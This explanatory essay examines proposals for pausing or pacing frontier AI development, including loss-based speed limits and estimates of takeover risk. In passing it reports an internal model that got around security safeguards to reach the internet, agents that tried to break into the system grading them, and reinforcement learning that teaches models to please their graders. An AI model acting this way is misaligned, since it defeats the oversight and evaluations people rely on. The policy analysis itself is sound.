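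A rough calculation shows how difficult the choice is. If 20 in every 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones would catch 18 dangerous models, miss two, and stop 98 harmless ones. Fewer than one halt in six would be justified, which would soon make the rule unpopular. Christiano, defending his tenfold estimate, wrote that developers would need standards that flagged more than 90 percent of unsafe cases. Lifland thought even that was too low, and noted that stricter standards would mean a longer halt.

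Even when a test detects danger early, politics can delay the response until it is too late. In the 2023 debate, one participant replied to Shah that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments could not wait for an alarming result before starting. This is a good argument for agreeing on the trigger now, which a conditional treaty would let governments do. It supports starting the pause itself now only if the danger is likely to arrive before the treaty is in place.

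The test may also come too late to be safe. Alaga and Schuett warn that a model could already be so dangerous that pausing its training would not be enough. They also compare some tests to gain-of-function research, because testers deliberately try to bring out the behaviour they fear. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test. Developers would therefore have to strongly contain a new model before testing it, even though no result yet required them to.

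## Could governments limit the speed of development instead?

Under a conditional pause, companies don't have to stop until a test finds danger, which may be too late. Pacing would slow them down before then, while letting them keep training new models. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares this to flattening a curve, with development going faster while security is good and slower when institutions can't keep up. Leicht still regards a pause as a blunder but expects governments to try pacing soon. But "no one knows what that means", and policymakers may adopt a flawed version later if nobody works out the details now.

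### How company leaders came to ask for it

In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask for a pause or for a slowdown yet.

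Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate to slow the race if it was to survive. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only internationally and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Critics say the same about a pause.

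In September Amodei asked for the slowdown itself, though he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his view, studying alignment on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access its employees have, so that somebody can check its promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
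2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, because some of these agreements raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The second step can have only a limited effect without the third. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei conceded that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

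Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but within an hour of the essay's publication he wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November and quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Some news outlets correctly reported that training was delayed, but others wrote that the model itself would slip to January. Training will start in January at the earliest, so customers will get the model later than that.

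In a separate decision, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The pause delayed some launches.

Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work, on top of the dozens it moved earlier.

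Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed their own limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They expected these limits to change over time.

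Amodei also outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases.

The most specific part of Amodei's proposal is the speed limit. He wants to prevent a chain of models from each building its successor with no human involved, while still allowing the routine jobs AI companies have long used models for, such as writing code that filters training data. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version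 as an experiment.

### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, and wrote that if they didn't, people would know "this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit.

A speed limit could benefit the companies that asked for it. If everyone slows down equally, today's leader stays in front. All the companies could also spend less on training while continuing to sell their existing models, much as members of a cartel profit by agreeing to produce less. A newcomer would no longer be able to overtake them through a burst of rapid progress.

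Others also doubted the companies' sincerity. Anthropic had earlier suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably come forward if the company were deceiving people about such a public promise. The evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic are better placed to check, if the company lets them publish what they find.

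Amodei's proposals don't seem designed to favor the industry. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it followed the federal rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want one weak national law and protection from lawsuits. Anthropic has also acted without its competitors, which partly meets Sacks's challenge.

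A company can also be sincere in asking for rules while continuing its own development. One commenter supposed that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if the most careful company leads, and 60 percent if a less careful one does. Under those odds, the careful company would make things worse by dropping out, but it could still want everyone to slow down. This reasoning is convenient for people who believe their own company is the most careful, and employees of several companies may believe this about their own at once.

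A rule's vulnerability to regulatory capture depends on which companies it restrains. Expensive paperwork can price out any company, but a ban on using the newest models for AI research most restricts the company with the best new model. A rival further behind could often do its research nearly as well with older models. Sacks's charge is therefore a good reason to examine each rule separately, but a weaker reason to reject pacing altogether.

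### Four ways to set a limit

In August, shortly after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow American companies. It suggested starting with the simplest and moving to rules that are better in principle but harder to run. The second and third proposals are alternatives to each other.

| Option | Limit | What auditors would check | Main weaknesses its authors name |
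|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary full stop | No improvement of frontier models, for instance because all compute serves outside customers | Where the compute goes | Companies can store up training data and make existing models cheaper to run |
| Shares of compute | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Where the compute goes, and whether research appears in public | Gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak |
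| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | What researchers use each model for | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | A maximum chance of catastrophe, about 1% a month in the example | Independent estimates of each company's risk | Depends on judgement, which companies and governments can influence |

The second option limits how a company divides its compute, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would improve capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Companies could also try to get around the limit through their customers, for example by having another firm generate training data with the model and then buying that data. The proposal would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers'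 data.

Safety research can be hard to tell apart from capability research, so the group wants companies to publish it instead of asking auditors to classify it. If a company used the compute reserved for safety research to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the results for free. But publication might also discourage companies from testing safety methods on their best systems, because the published code could reveal how those systems work. The group would start by reserving a minimum of about 5 percent of compute, let companies keep some work secret with approval, and raise the share to 25 percent if this produced useful safety work.

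By November, members of the group had proposed a simpler version. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. Governments or the companies themselves could then cap the share used for capabilities. In their made-up example of a disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent for serving customers.

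The formula for software progress that Greenblatt uses gives a rough idea of the effect. If progress depends on research compute to the power 0.45, a cut from 64 to 15 percent slows it to

(15/64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52,

or about half its former speed. A cut to 5 percent slows it to about a third. Progress would actually fall further, because AI systems now do some of the research and they need compute to run. Nobody has tested the exponent on cuts this large, though.

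**Older models only.** The nine-month rule works much like Amodei's waiting period but lasts at least three times as long. Such a wait has more effect as AI development speeds up. If each generation of models helps build the next and this takes a year, a 90-day wait could lengthen the cycle by at most a quarter. If AI later shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait could make it up to four times as long. The true delay would be smaller in both cases because researchers would keep working with older models during the wait.

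This rule appeals to people who disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Someone who doubts that AI will soon improve itself rapidly has little reason to oppose the rule, because if they are right, it would change very little. The public would also usually get a new model before the company could use it for research, so outsiders would have a chance to find faults first. The rule would also delay by nine months any attempt by a model to sabotage research or make the next model share its aims.

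### How much time would the limits gain?

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated the effects using a model of how AI speeds up its own development. The first three estimates in the table come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last comes from Larsen and Dean. All are rough, and Lifland's are medians from wide ranges.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
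|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for the first milestone and 3.5 to 5 months for the second |
| A 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | About a year until AI's improvement of itself takes off |

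The six-week delay slows AI so little because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it. When training starts, they can use the better methods they have found and recover most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic makes its weights harder to steal, which was one purpose of the delay. But it slows AI much less than the word "pause" in some headlines suggests.

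Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably not be enough, and they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable. Lifland disagrees with Amodei on this point more than on any particular rule. Amodei believes that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he mentions international coordination only briefly in his second essay. Lifland thinks very low risk would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international agreement, and resume slowly only if China refused.

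The group also disagrees about when to begin. All its members favour aggressive pacing once companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Waiting for it is risky because by the time everybody agrees it has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. Governments that start with mild limits now would at least learn how to enforce them.

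### From a 75 percent risk to 40 percent

The fourth option would limit the danger directly. Independent assessors with full access to each company would estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would average their estimates. A company whose average exceeded the limit would have to lower its risk. It could slow down, but it could also choose a safer and less efficient design, monitor its models more closely, or withdraw a model that had misbehaved, which the other three options would not reward.

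In the AI Futures Project's example, development at full speed takes a year and a half to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. The group supposes that a cap on risk could lower this chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It calculates that, with three frontier companies, each could incur about a 1 percent risk of takeover per month under the cap.

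The figures fit together if the companies' risks are equal and independent. The chance that one of three companies loses control within *n* months is then

1 − (1 − *h*)^(3*n*),

where *h* is each company's monthly risk. At 1 percent a month, the total passes 30 percent after a year and reaches 40 percent after about 17 months. Development at full speed, with a total of 75 percent over 18 months, corresponds to about 2.5 percent a month. The cap would therefore require each company to cut its monthly risk by around 60 percent.

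Under the formula, a fixed monthly cap also allows more total risk the longer development takes. If companies took two and a half years instead of 18 months and each stayed at 1 percent a month, the total risk would be about 60 percent. To keep it at 40 percent, each would have to stay below about 0.6 percent a month. Going slowly helps only if companies use the time to make each month safer. The group expects risk to be lower early on and higher later, so it would set the maximum for a single month above the average.

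These numbers are invented, and the group calls the threshold enormously high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A legislator would find it very hard to defend a law that permitted a 40 percent chance of losing control of the world, even if the alternative were worse.

The authors list several further weaknesses:

- assessors may get the risk wrong, and the government may not listen to them;
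- companies would press the assessors to find them safe;
- a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a limit on compute that applies equally to everyone;
- companies would concentrate on lowering next month's risk and might neglect alignment research that pays off years later;
- a monthly estimate can easily miss wider dangers, such as the chance that somebody steals the company's discoveries.

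In August the group still thought the fourth option was probably the best in the long run, after more preparation. By the end of November one of its researchers, Westover (2026), was arguing against using anything similar now, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Westover compared the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is can't be sure how well the brakes will work. Westover also thinks nobody knows how to make a convincing argument that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, assessors would probably approve such models anyway, and companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval". This kind of capture is more worrying than the one Sacks described, because it could happen even if everyone had asked for the rules in good faith.

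### Pretraining loss as a speedometer

To limit the speed of development, governments need a way to measure it. A cap on training compute limits progress less as methods improve, so OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the result of training instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of data. Better prediction should therefore be a general measure of progress.

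*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the fragment that actually came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* fragments is

−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent. Researchers also use *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

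Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

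The loss has been falling much faster lately. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate, but between five and six months at the new one. The second line covers less than a year, so it is an unreliable basis for a forecast, but it suggests that a limit near 0.70 could start to matter in 2027.

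Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward them for completing tasks. The table gives his examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The right-hand column shows each model's score on AECI, an index of general capability.

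| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed never to go below 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

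The second drawback is that a company can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems. It can teach a model to please whoever grades it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to break into the system that graded them.

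The AI Futures Project had made some of the same points two days earlier. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very simple way to cheat, in which a company builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model gives every Z a probability of zero, its measured loss is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would spot this, but other tricks are harder to detect. If a model gave one fragment in twenty a tenth of the probability it should have, its loss would rise by about 0.12, more than the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

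Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. If so, a company could stay within the limit on loss and use that system to find a way past it. Meanwhile, researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods that nobody was allowed to use, and a thief or a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once.

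They support the proposal anyway. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and a limit on loss would still delay new capabilities. Companies could improve the standard as they noticed people gaming it, and could add limits on later training. A weak first limit might be useful mainly for getting competitors used to having one. The limit would need an independent body to run it, which Pachocki did not name, and a shared set of test data. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves.

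Kaplan wants to measure several things instead of one: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on them with OpenAI and other companies. Using several measures makes cheating harder, since a trick that hides progress on one may not work on the others. But it also gives companies more to argue about when the measures give different results.

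### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The last of Kaplan's measures is the most relevant to a speed limit, but it may be the hardest to define precisely. According to Constantin, Anthropic said a few weeks before announcing its delay that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. One way to meet that threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation.

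An outsider who knew only that a company's rate of progress had doubled could not tell how much AI had contributed. Greenblatt's formula multiplies research labour to the power 0.55 by compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, if research compute stayed the same, AI must have made the company's researchers about 3.5 times as productive. If compute tripled, an increase of about 44 percent in effective labour would be enough.

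Asking researchers how much time AI saves them doesn't show how much it speeds up development overall. If AI makes coding ten times as fast and coding is half of the work, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast, because people still have to do the other half. There is also no identical company working without AI to compare Anthropic with. METR's finding that OpenAI's loss is falling seven times as fast has the same limitation, because more compute, better data and new methods, whether found by people or AI systems, could each account for part of the change.

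Given this uncertainty, a government that wants to act soon has reason to prefer rules that do not depend on measuring how much AI speeds up research. An auditor does not need that measurement to check how much compute a company uses for each kind of work, or when it finished training the model its researchers are using.
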